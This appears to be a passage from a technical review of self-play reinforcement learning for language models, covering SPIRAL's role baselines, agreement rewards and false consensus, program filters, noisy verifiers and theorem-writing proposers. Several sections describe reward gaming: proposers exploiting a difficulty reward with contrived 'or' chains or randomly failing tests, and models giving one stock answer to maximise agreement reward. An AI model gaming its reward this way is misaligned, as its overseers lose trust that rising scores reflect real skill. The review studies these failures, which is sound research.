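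Chen and colleagues conclude that the critic keeps improving when games are balanced, and suspect that it overfits when they are lopsided. They had rebalanced the critic's data to half right and half wrong judgments, so the lopsided results did not enter training as lopsided rewards. A lack of variety is a more likely problem, because if the critic rarely errs, its few errors have to fill half the training set. The successful version also restarted from the original critic instead of continuing from the improved one, which may explain some of its success.

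In a game with rewards of +1 and −1, a win rate of 13.2% means an average reward of −0.74. If the adversary trained on the raw results without a baseline, most updates would make it less likely to repeat what it had just written, with little indication of what to write instead. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues select the adversary's training examples so that one third are wins and two thirds are failures, and subtract their average reward of −0.33. A win then counts as +1.33 and a failure as −0.67. Seirênes uses the clean success rate to similar effect. SPIRAL, a self-play system built on games, keeps a separate baseline for each role.

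A baseline stops the penalties from accumulating, but it can't make a losing adversary win. When every hint fails, the rewards in Seirênes shrink to noise around zero and the adversary learns almost nothing. Chen and colleagues restored the balance by hand, with an older opponent. In Seirênes, the two roles stayed close enough for the hints to keep working without an older opponent, possibly because the roles share weights. A model that gets better at solving problems probably also gets better at inventing convincing mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet tried separate models.

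A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 and an additional loss that kept the models close to supervised examples also helped keep SPC stable. But Chen and colleagues did test one part of the adversary's reward, a penalty for altered steps that did no damage, by removing it. Without that penalty, the share of the adversary's steps that derailed the solving model fell from 21.5% before any self-play to 12.1% after training.

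## SPIRAL, where gradients spiked and the model stopped reasoning

Seirênes and SPC both subtract a baseline from the adversary's reward. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to play both sides of simple games, once with a separate baseline for each side and once with none. Without the baselines, the gradients spiked and then almost vanished, and the model stopped writing out its reasoning. The collapse is clear, but it is less clear that the noise from the missing baselines was large enough to cause it.

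### One model on both sides of the board

SPIRAL uses three two-player games, which are TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn Poker is a simplified poker with a three-card deck, from which each player gets one card. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade resources that they value differently. A single model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which side it is on. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

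The main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and lasted 400 steps of 128 samples each, or 51,200 turns in total. By the end of training, games averaged about 9.6 moves, so each late update used only about 13 games.

The two rewards always cancel, so the average reward stays at zero however well the model plays. The model's win rate against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier is hardly more informative, since it was 52.3% at step 16 and 50.9% at step 384. Progress is visible only against an outside opponent. The model's average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 12.5% before training to 67.4% at step 400.

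### A built-in edge and how to subtract it

Suppose the rules favor the first player, who wins 60% of games and loses 40%. The first player's average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and the second player's is −0.2, whether both are beginners or both are experts. A baseline shared by both sides is the average of all the rewards, which is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing. Over 100 games, the first player's responses get a total weight of +20 and the second player's get −20. The update therefore favors the first player's responses and discourages the second player's, even though the difference comes from the rules.

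With unlimited samples, this extra push would do no harm. If the update raises every response in proportion to how often the model produces it, the probabilities don't change, because they have to sum to one. As *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes, a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so sharing one adds noise but no bias. But a batch of 13 games contains only a tiny fraction of what the model might write, so the first player's surplus reinforces whatever it happened to write, and the second player's deficit moves probability toward responses that weren't in the batch.

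Liu and colleagues' remedy is role-conditioned advantage estimation, which keeps a running average for each role in each game:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

R is the reward the role just received, b is the role's baseline, and A is the advantage. With α at 0.95, each new result has a weight of 5%, and its influence halves after about 14 more games. In the example, the first player's baseline settles around +0.2 and the second player's around −0.2.

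| Result | Advantage, shared baseline | Advantage, separate baselines |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +1 | +0.8 |
| First player loses | −1 | −1.2 |
| Second player wins | +1 | +1.2 |
| Second player loses | −1 | −0.8 |

The first player's average advantage is now 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0, and the second player's is also zero. An expected win earns less than an upset. (The published algorithm updates b before subtracting it, which shrinks all four values by 5% and has no other effect.)

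The average has to keep updating because the first player's advantage changes as the model learns. In SPIRAL's self-play games, the first player won 42.7% of the time before training, 48.7% at step 128 and 62.4% at step 400. Ignoring draws, its average reward went from about −0.15 to +0.25, so a correction fixed at the start would have had the wrong sign by the end.

### The run without separate baselines

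In the ablation, Liu and colleagues compared their method with plain REINFORCE without a baseline. Because the two players' rewards cancel, this is nearly the same as using one baseline for both players.

Without the correction, the gradient norm started higher and spiked erratically, then fell to nearly zero after about step 200. The reasoning traces shrank from about 3,500 characters to almost none. In one published response, the model leaves its reasoning section empty and plays "bet". Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks dropped from 35% to 12% at around step 150. Accuracy on general reasoning benchmarks fell only from 44% to 40%, perhaps because they are multiple-choice and a model can often pick an answer without reasoning. With the correction, the gradient norm stayed around 0.1 throughout and the model kept reasoning.

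The mathematics score collapsed before the gradient norm reached its floor, so anyone monitoring only the norm would have seen an unstable run appear to settle just after the model had lost most of its mathematical ability.

The near-zero gradient must have come mostly from the log-probability gradient in REINFORCE rather than from identical rewards, because every decisive game still produced a +1 and a −1. If the model gives its chosen token a probability p, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that token's raw score is 1 − p. This is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. A model that nearly always writes the same few tokens therefore has almost no gradient, whether it wins or loses. When both sides write the same text, the winner's and loser's gradients also largely cancel.

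The model can't easily get out of this state, because it would have to win by reasoning to learn that reasoning helps, and it has stopped reasoning. Convergence on perfect play would look different. In Kuhn Poker, an ideal second player holding the worst card still bluffs a third of the time when the first player checks, so its choices stay uncertain and individual batches keep producing sizable gradients.

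Reasoning traces can shorten without the model collapsing. In a run with the correction, average reasoning per turn fell from 4,061 tokens to 1,609 by step 128, then recovered to 2,032 by step 400, while the win rate against Gemini rose throughout. The early drop was steep enough to trigger a simple alarm on length. The mathematics score would have been a better indicator of collapse, since training on games does not reward it directly.

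The ablation covers one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The emptied response is a move in Kuhn Poker, so the evidence bears more on that game than on the other two. Liu and colleagues also trained several other models with separate baselines but did not run the ablation on those models. They repeated their main training on all three games with three random seeds, and the average over eight benchmarks was 44.5%, give or take 0.5 points, up from 34.0% before training. They did not repeat the ablation across seeds, so it is unknown how often a run without separate baselines would collapse.

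The collapse happened at a learning rate of 0.000001, the same as in Seirênes, so a low learning rate does not guarantee stability. However, each SPIRAL update used 128 responses, compared with 1,024 for each reasoner update in Seirênes.

### Whether noise explains the collapse

Liu and colleagues argue that noisy gradients made the model swing between extreme strategies until it settled on short responses, which produce less noise. The link between length and noise is plausible because their loss does not divide by length, so a longer response adds more terms, and more noise, to the gradient.

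The baseline removes little noise, however. In a game without draws, the square of the reward is always 1, and subtracting a role's average reward μ reduces the mean square of the advantage to 1 − μ². That is 0.96 at a 60% win rate and 0.94 at the 62.4% that SPIRAL reached. The running average is also noisy. With α at 0.95, its standard deviation is about 0.16, nearly as large as the average reward of 0.2 that it estimates at a 60% win rate. This noise cancels more than half of the 4% reduction.

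The saving would be much larger in a lopsided game. If one side won 90% of the time, the mean square would drop to 0.36. Some games may have been that uneven early on, when they lasted 1.7 moves on average, because a player who makes an invalid move loses. The published win rates are averages, so such games could have occurred without being visible in them. But a 60-to-40 edge seems too small to explain a collapse this way.

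Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, give a more general formula for the effect. They study agents that cooperate on a task and share its final reward. If training normalizes all agents' rewards together, the mean squared gradient of agent k grows roughly in proportion to

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μₖ and σₖ² are the mean and variance of the rewards on the turns when that agent acts, and μ and σ² are those of the whole group. For the 60–40 game, the formula gives (0.96 + 0.04) / 1 = 1, or no inflation at all. Cooperating agents can fare much worse. Suppose a team answers 90% of questions correctly but calls its search agent only for hard ones, half of which it gets right. The search agent's factor is (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09, or about 4.6.

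Experiments by Feng and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained a team of three agents to answer questions by searching. Joint normalization produced frequent gradient spikes, the largest in the search agent, and separate baselines removed most of them. In one setup, where each agent was a separate 7-billion-parameter model, the jointly normalized team learned never to call the search agent and averaged 28.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, against 43.8% with separate baselines. In the other three search setups, the gain from separate baselines was only 1.1 to 2.4 points.

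In *MARSHAL*, a closer comparison with SPIRAL, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. As in SPIRAL, they subtract a separate average for each player, and they also tested pooling the players instead. The scores below are normalized game returns, where higher is better.

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate averages (first / second player) | Pooled average (first / second player) |
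|---|---|---|---|
| TicTacToe | TicTacToe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 82.7 / 31.2 |
| Kuhn Poker | Kuhn Poker | 79.0 / 22.5 | 75.4 / 19.6 |
| Kuhn Poker | Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game | 63.9 / 62.1 | 35.7 / 21.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | Mini Hanabi | 55.6 (joint score) | 52.5 (joint score) |

Pooling the roles badly hurt the poker model on a game it had not trained on. The other changes were modest, and the TicTacToe model improved as first player. Yuan and colleagues conclude that separating the roles is critical only where their returns differ, and they barely differ in Hanabi.

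A pooled average alone is evidently not enough to make a model collapse, but the two experiments differ in ways that could matter. Yuan and colleagues started from a model that could already reason at length, whereas SPIRAL's ablation started from a base model. Yuan and colleagues also deducted 10 points for an invalid move, so the two players' rewards no longer canceled out and even a pooled average removed some noise. SPIRAL is best read as showing that separate baselines helped a fragile run, for reasons that may include lopsided early games or bad luck in that single run.

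### SPAG, which trained only on wins

Earlier work on a word game had run into trouble with losses. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a method they call SPAG to train LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B on the game Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to make the defender say it without realizing, while the defender tries to work out the word and announce it. The models first learned the rules by imitating games played by GPT-4. They then went through three rounds in which each model played against a copy of itself and trained on the stored games.

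Cheng and colleagues found that negative advantages could destabilize training and damage the models' general language ability. A positive advantage can raise a response's probability only as far as 1, but a negative advantage can lower its log-probability without limit, and the lost probability goes to text that nobody has scored. The SPAG objective had a KL penalty but no clipping to stop such a fall.

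They responded by discarding lost games, so the attacker and defender each trained only on games they had won. They kept the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.2, and added a supervised loss on ordinary instructions to preserve general skills. LLaMA's average over eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 after imitation to 52.6 after the third round. This was a useful gain, but the training was much shorter than the long runs in which later systems collapse.

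Discarding each player's lost games wastes data, since each decisive game then trains only one side. In the 60–40 game, the first player would learn from 60 games in 100 and the second from 40. Neither would learn directly from its defeats, and blunders in games it won would be reinforced.

SPIRAL and MARSHAL keep the losses and subtract each role's average instead. In the 60–40 example, every loss still has a negative advantage, and the first player's losses now have a larger one, −1.2. SPIRAL trained stably with such values, so negative advantages don't necessarily destabilize training, at least with fresh games and a low learning rate.

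Not all later work separates the roles. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) normalizes over every agent's samples in the batch, on the grounds that agents later in a chain receive different inputs in each rollout, which makes GRPO's comparison of rollouts for the same prompt ill-defined. This is a good argument against comparing by prompt, but it doesn't rule out averaging separately for each role across the whole batch.

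## Training that rewards agreement and drifts from correct answers

A model rewarded for how well its own answers agree can earn reward by being consistently wrong, which isn't possible in SPIRAL because the rules of the game determine who has won. Pu and colleagues tested an agreement reward in self-play, with and without a filter on the programs that enter training. On Python programs, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed, whatever the reward. They conclude that filtering the data matters more than designing the reward. The filter clearly helped, but their runs lasted at most 700 steps, and other researchers have seen agreement rewards lead to collapse on ordinary mathematics problems that no such filter would reject.

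### From 16 answers to a reward

A grounded reward checks each of the reasoner's 16 predictions against the interpreter's output. The agreement reward instead gives each prediction a score of k/16, where k is the number of the 16 predictions that give that same answer.

Suppose the program prints 8. Ten responses predict 7, four predict 8, and the other two each give an answer of their own.

| Prediction | Responses | Agreement reward | Advantage | Grounded reward |
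|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (wrong) | 10 | 0.625 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 8 (right) | 4 | 0.25 | −0.96 | 1 |
| Two others (wrong) | 1 each | 0.0625 | −1.82 | 0 |

The update makes 7 more likely and 8 less likely. If 15 of the 16 responses later give 7, the one that still gives 8 gets an advantage of −3.87. Once all 16 give 7, they all receive the maximum reward and every advantage is zero, so training no longer corrects the wrong answer. When the most common answer is right, the same process reinforces it, which is why such training often starts well.

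To detect false consensus, Pu and colleagues log the average agreement reward minus the share of correct answers. In the group above, this gap is 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21. When all 16 agree on 7, the gap is 1. Measuring it requires the true outputs, which the training does not need.

### Seven runs on two tasks

All runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base. The filter runs each program twice and admits it to the pool only if it finishes and prints the same output both times. Without the filter, any proposal that the software can parse enters the pool.

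The proposer's reward also has two versions. The grounded version measures the reasoner's success against the interpreter's output, and the ungrounded version measures it against the output the proposer claimed.

For a second task, Pu and colleagues replaced Python with a tiny language of 15 operators, in which every valid expression takes two whole numbers and returns a whole number. The language is new to the model, and its interpreter always returns the same result for the same input.

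| Proposer checks against | Reasoner's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Interpreter | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |
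| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |

The filter clearly made a difference in Python. Its benefit in the small language is less certain. That test has 150 expressions, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points, and the filtered runs are barely distinguishable from the unfiltered run that scored 58%. The drops to 38% and 18% are much too large to be due to chance.

### False consensus and ambiguous programs

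The unfiltered runs collapsed in two ways. With the agreement reward, the reasoner settled on shared wrong answers, and the gap on Python reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. The gap also grew in the small language, though less, so false consensus can occur even when program output is unambiguous.

With the grounded reward, training went wrong because the proposer began to write Python whose output depends on side effects, on how the machine displays decimals, or on hash randomization, which can change the order of some collections from run to run. The recorded output is only one of several possible outputs, so even a reasoner that understands the program perfectly will often score 0. The proposer's reward for difficulty encourages such programs. Neither grounded run collapsed in the small language, which has no ambiguous expressions.

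The filter clearly blocks ambiguous programs, but why it also prevents false consensus is less obvious, since it never checks whether the reasoner's majority answer is right. A plausible explanation is that correct reasoning about a valid program leads to the same output each time, so responses can agree by being correct. A program that crashes has no correct output, so the easiest way to agree is to give a stock reply. Because the weights are shared, the model can then start giving stock replies to valid programs too. Pu and colleagues observed that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, but they did not test how stock replies spread to valid programs.

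### Why a proposer with the truth made things worse

Without the filter, and with the reasoner rewarded for agreement, training on Python collapsed faster with the grounded proposer than with the ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer with access to the truth writes cleaner, better-structured programs, which lets the reasoner reach a consensus more quickly. The agreement reward does not require that consensus to be correct.

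This explanation fits poorly with the filtered runs. If it were correct, the filter should have sped up the collapse, because it admits only clean programs, yet both filtered runs with an agreement reward were stable. The explanation also fits poorly with the observation that ambiguous tasks are the easiest to agree on.

Another possible explanation is the proposer's reward. A grounded proposer earns the maximum when all eight test attempts give the same wrong output, so it learns to find programs on which the reasoner is confidently wrong. The agreement reward then reinforces those wrong answers. An ungrounded proposer is worse at finding such programs because the outputs it claims are often wrong. This can't be the full explanation either, because the incentive was the same in the stable filtered run.

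The effect needs to be replicated. Pu and colleagues do not report how much results vary across random seeds, and in the small language the run with the grounded proposer ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the run with the ungrounded one.

### A filter that leaks

Pu and colleagues next let the filter admit each failing program with a fixed probability, the leak rate, while admitting every valid one. They tried seven leak rates from 0% to 100%, with an ungrounded proposer and an agreement reward.

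At a 5% leak, the training gap rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction problems hardly changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy then fell from 65.1% at a 20% leak to 0.4% at a 40% leak. A broader average, which includes easier problems and other kinds of task, did not reflect this fall. At the 40% leak it was 32.9%, slightly above the 31.3% measured before training, so only a comparison with the strict filter, which reached 61.9%, would have revealed a problem. At a 70% leak, the average dropped below its starting value, but only from 31.6% to 30.5%.

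The leak rate is not the share of bad programs in the pool, which also depends on how many proposals fail.

| Share of proposals that fail | Bad programs in the pool, 5% leak | Bad programs in the pool, 40% leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 29% |
| 90% | 31% | 78% |

If the proposer proposes more and more programs that fail, contamination grows even at a constant leak rate. This feedback could explain why accuracy collapsed abruptly between 20% and 40%.

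In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, then fell to 42.0% at step 450, against 67.4% for the strict run. At step 500 it was 48.1%, against 68.6%. Pu and colleagues conclude that a leak does harm even after the model has stabilized. But a 5% leak from the first step had barely reduced accuracy. Either a late leak is worse than an early one, for which there is no obvious reason, or results vary a lot between runs. If results do vary that much, the exact thresholds in the sweep are also uncertain.

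### Running out of new programs

The strict filter prevented collapse, but training still stagnated. The fully grounded run improved quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new programs, then improved more slowly by revisiting old ones until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Late in the strict run of the leak experiment, only about 0.7% of the 128 programs the proposer wrote per step entered the pool, which is less than one new program per step.

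A looser filter did not help. The share of admitted programs stayed flat at leak rates up to 20% and rose only where training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues infer that the main obstacle was finding programs of suitable difficulty, and suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. A correct grader does not solve this problem, because proposers can stop being useful even when a proof checker verifies every answer.

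### Whether the filter matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues write that no reward they tested was sufficient without the filter, which is true of Python but not of the small language. There, with the filter off, both runs with a grounded reasoner stayed near their starting accuracy and both runs with an agreement reward fell well below it, so the reward determined the outcome. They respond that an interpreter with unambiguous outputs acts as a built-in filter. That is reasonable, but it broadens the claim from filters to whether the tasks have definite answers.

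Each role also had only two rewards, and both of the proposer's rewards give the top score to a program that the reasoner never gets right. The filter therefore had to remove programs that the reward encouraged. A reward that peaks at a 50% success rate and falls to zero at 0% would discourage unpredictable programs. Giving a score of zero to any program whose output changes between runs would also discourage them. This second option uses the same check as the filter, so filtering and reward design overlap.

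These results all come from one 4-billion-parameter model. They support checking that generated tasks have a definite answer before training on them, but they don't show that filters matter more than rewards in general. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes collapse as the default when either the filter or the grounding of the reward fails. The seven runs contradict this, because training was stable with the filter on and an ungrounded reward.

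### Collapse without a proposer

Training on existing problems shows the effect of an agreement reward when the problems are sound. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without using the reference answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and those with the most common final answer received a reward of 1.

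On two of the three training sets, accuracy on other contests peaked at about the same level as in training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then fell sharply. As it fell, the reward and the reference KL jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the problem. Average token entropy could have looked healthy, because the random text had high entropy and only the final answer was fixed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer because its other responses did.

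A check for definite answers would not have removed these problems, so it can't keep an agreement reward safe indefinitely. Pu and colleagues may have stopped their filtered runs too early to see a collapse. Their tasks may also have been easier, which would help avoid one. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it kept improving through three passes over the data.

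He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings would solve the problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five intrinsic rewards, based on agreement or on the model's confidence, and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. Performance rose and then fell under nearly every setting. Even a combination of the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. One reward, based on the probability of the whole response, led to very short answers, while two based on entropy led to repetition. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four confidence-based rewards in programming, with early gains and a growing risk of reinforcing wrong solutions.

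He and colleagues also prove that if the most common answer to a problem never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. This result follows largely from its assumptions, and it covers one problem at a time, so it doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. An experiment supports the single-problem result. They trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, and training changed whether its preferred answer was right in only three cases.

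Collapse seems to depend more on the supply of new problems than on whether the majority votes are correct. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. A model trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong still improved on two contests. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse with 30 problems. They suggest that the model quickly settles on one answer per problem, after which no training signal remains and training effectively stops. A large set keeps producing new disagreements, and the simplest way to resolve them all is to give the same answer to every problem.

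On this account, a proposer that never runs out of new programs would make an agreement reward more dangerous. The stagnation under the strict filter may have protected the reasoner by returning it to programs on which its answers already agreed.

Shafayat and colleagues found two remedies that need little or no labeled data. One is to take the votes from a frozen copy of the starting model, so that the labels don't change if the model drifts toward a false consensus. This kept training stable with similar accuracy. The other is to stop training when accuracy peaks, which they could detect using true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems. The leak experiment suggests that such a validation set should be chosen carefully, because a broad average can miss a collapse on the task the model is practicing.

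### Why KL penalties and clipping did not help

In the runs that collapsed, Pu and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight β of 0.01 and clipping at 0.2. Shafayat and colleagues also used a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001.

A formula that He and colleagues use shows how little such weights restrain a model. Suppose the majority answer has probability p under the reference model and earns 1, while all other answers earn 0. If that reward stays fixed, the policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty gives the majority answer a probability of

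p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

When p is 0.4, this is 0.64 for β = 1, 0.99 for β = 0.2, and indistinguishable from 1 for β = 0.01. A penalty strong enough to prevent consensus would also prevent most useful learning, because the formula is the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

Clipping acts within a single batch, but false consensus builds up over hundreds of modest updates in the same direction. Clipping would also rarely have taken effect, because Pu and colleagues went through each batch only once.

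### How wrong a checker can be

A vote can be seen as a checker that makes mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a threshold for such checkers from a simplified model of GRPO. They define

J = (share of right answers that the checker accepts) − (share of wrong answers that it accepts)

A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin flip has a J of 0. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

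dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and noise only slows this down. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. Clipping makes no difference to the direction as long as the steps are small. A KL penalty stops p short of 0 or 1, but it can't turn a misleading checker into a useful one.

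They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with the KL penalty off. The test software randomly accepted some wrong programs and rejected some right ones. Each score is an average over five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
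| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction near zero is clear. The claim that noisy training eventually catches up remains a prediction, because the noisier runs were still behind when they ended.

Pu and colleagues apply this measure to their leaky filter. At a 40% leak, J is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, far above zero, but the model still collapsed. They conclude that self-play tolerates less noise because bad programs also influence what the proposer writes next. That may be true, but the comparison mixes mistakes in judging answers, which Rad and colleagues measure, with mistakes in admitting programs, which the leak rate measures. In the leaky runs, nothing checked the reasoner's answers.

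Treating the vote itself as the checker gives a more useful comparison. If the most common answer is right, a simple majority vote accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, so J is 1. In the earlier example, the program prints 8, but ten of the 16 responses predict 7. The vote rejects all four right answers and accepts ten of the twelve wrong ones, so J is −0.83. A majority vote is therefore perfect on some problems and misleading on others, and the proportion of each changes as the model learns. Rad and colleagues tested only error rates that were fixed and the same for every problem.

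### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Votes work better early in training than the negative J of a wrong vote would suggest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. All problems share the model's weights, and in a typical batch a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong votes on different problems mostly push the model in unrelated directions and cancel out, so they do lasting damage only when they push the same way.

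To test this, Wilson and colleagues used the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to compare the direction of the expected update under various faulty rewards with its direction under true answers. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. Random errors in 20% of the rewards gave 1.01. When the errors instead affected the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones, the value was 0.29 with 20% of the rewards wrong and −0.13 with 31% wrong. Majority voting gave 1.00.

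This explains the good start and suggests how the collapse might happen. Once a model begins to give the same stock answer to many problems, its errors are no longer unrelated. Wilson and colleagues did not follow training that far, but they found that over nine early steps the errors from voting already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Before training, the model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of problems in a standard test. By step 20, this had risen to 77.2% with training on votes and 84.5% with training on true answers.

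The difference between random and non-random errors helps explain why two studies seem to disagree about noisy rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the test results for randomly chosen groups of programs, redrawing the errors each time a problem came up. With 20% of groups flipped, Qwen3 8B scored within a percentage point of the run without added errors, although the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. When they replaced the tests with the judgments of a 4-billion-parameter model, whose errors aren't random, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704 in a single run.

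*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested training on wrong labels that stayed fixed. Earlier researchers had reported good results from labels that were supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those labels were right. After they removed the correct ones, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended training 8% to 10% less accurate than with true labels. The wrong labels were answers the same model had produced before training, and Zhu and Kang argue that training on them reinforced mistakes the model was already likely to make. A false consensus also turns the model's own mistakes into labels, but it keeps updating those labels to match the model's latest mistakes.

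## Proposers that write useless problems over long runs

A proof checker can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to write and prove theorems for about 200 rounds, longer than most earlier self-play runs. The proposer drifted toward long, contrived theorems. The reasoner could prove many of them, but doing so did little to help it solve the target problems. To counter the drift, they added a judge that scores every new theorem for quality. The drift is well documented, but the judge's benefit is small and uncertain. Showing the proposer which problems the reasoner can't yet solve helped more.

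### A reward with two factors

The theorems are written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Bailey and colleagues took a public collection of problems, from grade school to undergraduate level, and removed those that existing models solved easily or that appeared to be false, leaving 3,323 targets. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained on Lean, act as reasoner, proposer and judge. They don't share weights, and the judge's weights stay fixed.

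In each round, the reasoner makes eight attempts at every target. For each target that the reasoner has never solved, the proposer reads the target and writes one simpler theorem that should help with it. The reasoner then makes eight attempts at the new theorem. False theorems have no proof and receive no reward, so the checker partly serves the same purpose as the filter that Pu and colleagues tested.

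The proposer's reward is a difficulty term D multiplied by a quality score Q. If s is the share of the eight attempts that succeed,

D = 1 − s

except that D is 0 when s is 0 or when s is among the highest 30% in the batch. The judge rates the theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant assumptions as 0 or 1. Then

Q = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

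except that Q is 0 when complexity is 3 or 4. The best possible score is 8.

Suppose the target is a statement about the sides of a triangle, and the proposer writes the special case in which the sides are in order of length. The reasoner proves it in 2 of 8 attempts, so D is 0.75. The judge gives it 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity and finds no redundant assumption, so Q is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 4.5. If the proposer instead joins five unrelated claims with "or", and the reasoner again succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, D is still 0.75, but the complexity rating is 4, so the reward is 0. Without the judge, both theorems would earn 0.75.

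The training software rescales the rewards in each batch to run from 0 to 1 and uses them as weights in a REINFORCE update. Apart from a penalty for overlong responses, no weight is negative, so a useless theorem becomes less likely only because better ones become more likely.

### Why difficulty alone is easy to exploit

The difficulty term comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, who trained a single model to write and solve Python tasks. Their proposer also earns 1 − s, or nothing when s is 0 or 1. If the reasoner solves a task with probability p, the average reward over eight attempts is

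(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail. The expression peaks when p is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with tasks that the reasoner solves about a quarter of the time, regardless of their content.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, use a rescaled version of this reward to train a model that plants bugs in software and repairs them. They argue that a clever enough proposer could always earn the maximum reward without teaching the reasoner anything. If it can write the tests, it can make them fail at random with the ideal probability. Otherwise, it may still find one way to adjust difficulty and use only that, such as lengthening the numbers in a multiplication or chaining several medium problems together and requiring a solution to all of them. A reasoner that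 solves each of four problems 70% of the time solves all four about 24% of the time, which is close to the rate that earns the most reward. If the reasoner improves, the proposer can bring the rate back down by adding a fifth problem.

These arguments describe what an ideal proposer would do, and Wei and colleagues note that a real one may never discover such strategies. They did see a milder version of the problem with a plain prompt, when the planted bugs degenerated into superficial one-line edits that taught the reasoner little. Prompts that asked for large deletions or reversals of past changes worked better.

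Chains of "or" give a theorem-writing proposer a similar way to adjust difficulty. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one of the three. Adding an easy claim to a theorem that the reasoner never proves can raise the solve rate above zero, and burying that claim in a long statement can keep the rate below one. Bailey and colleagues didn't test whether this is why their proposer adopted such chains, but the explanation is consistent with the reward.

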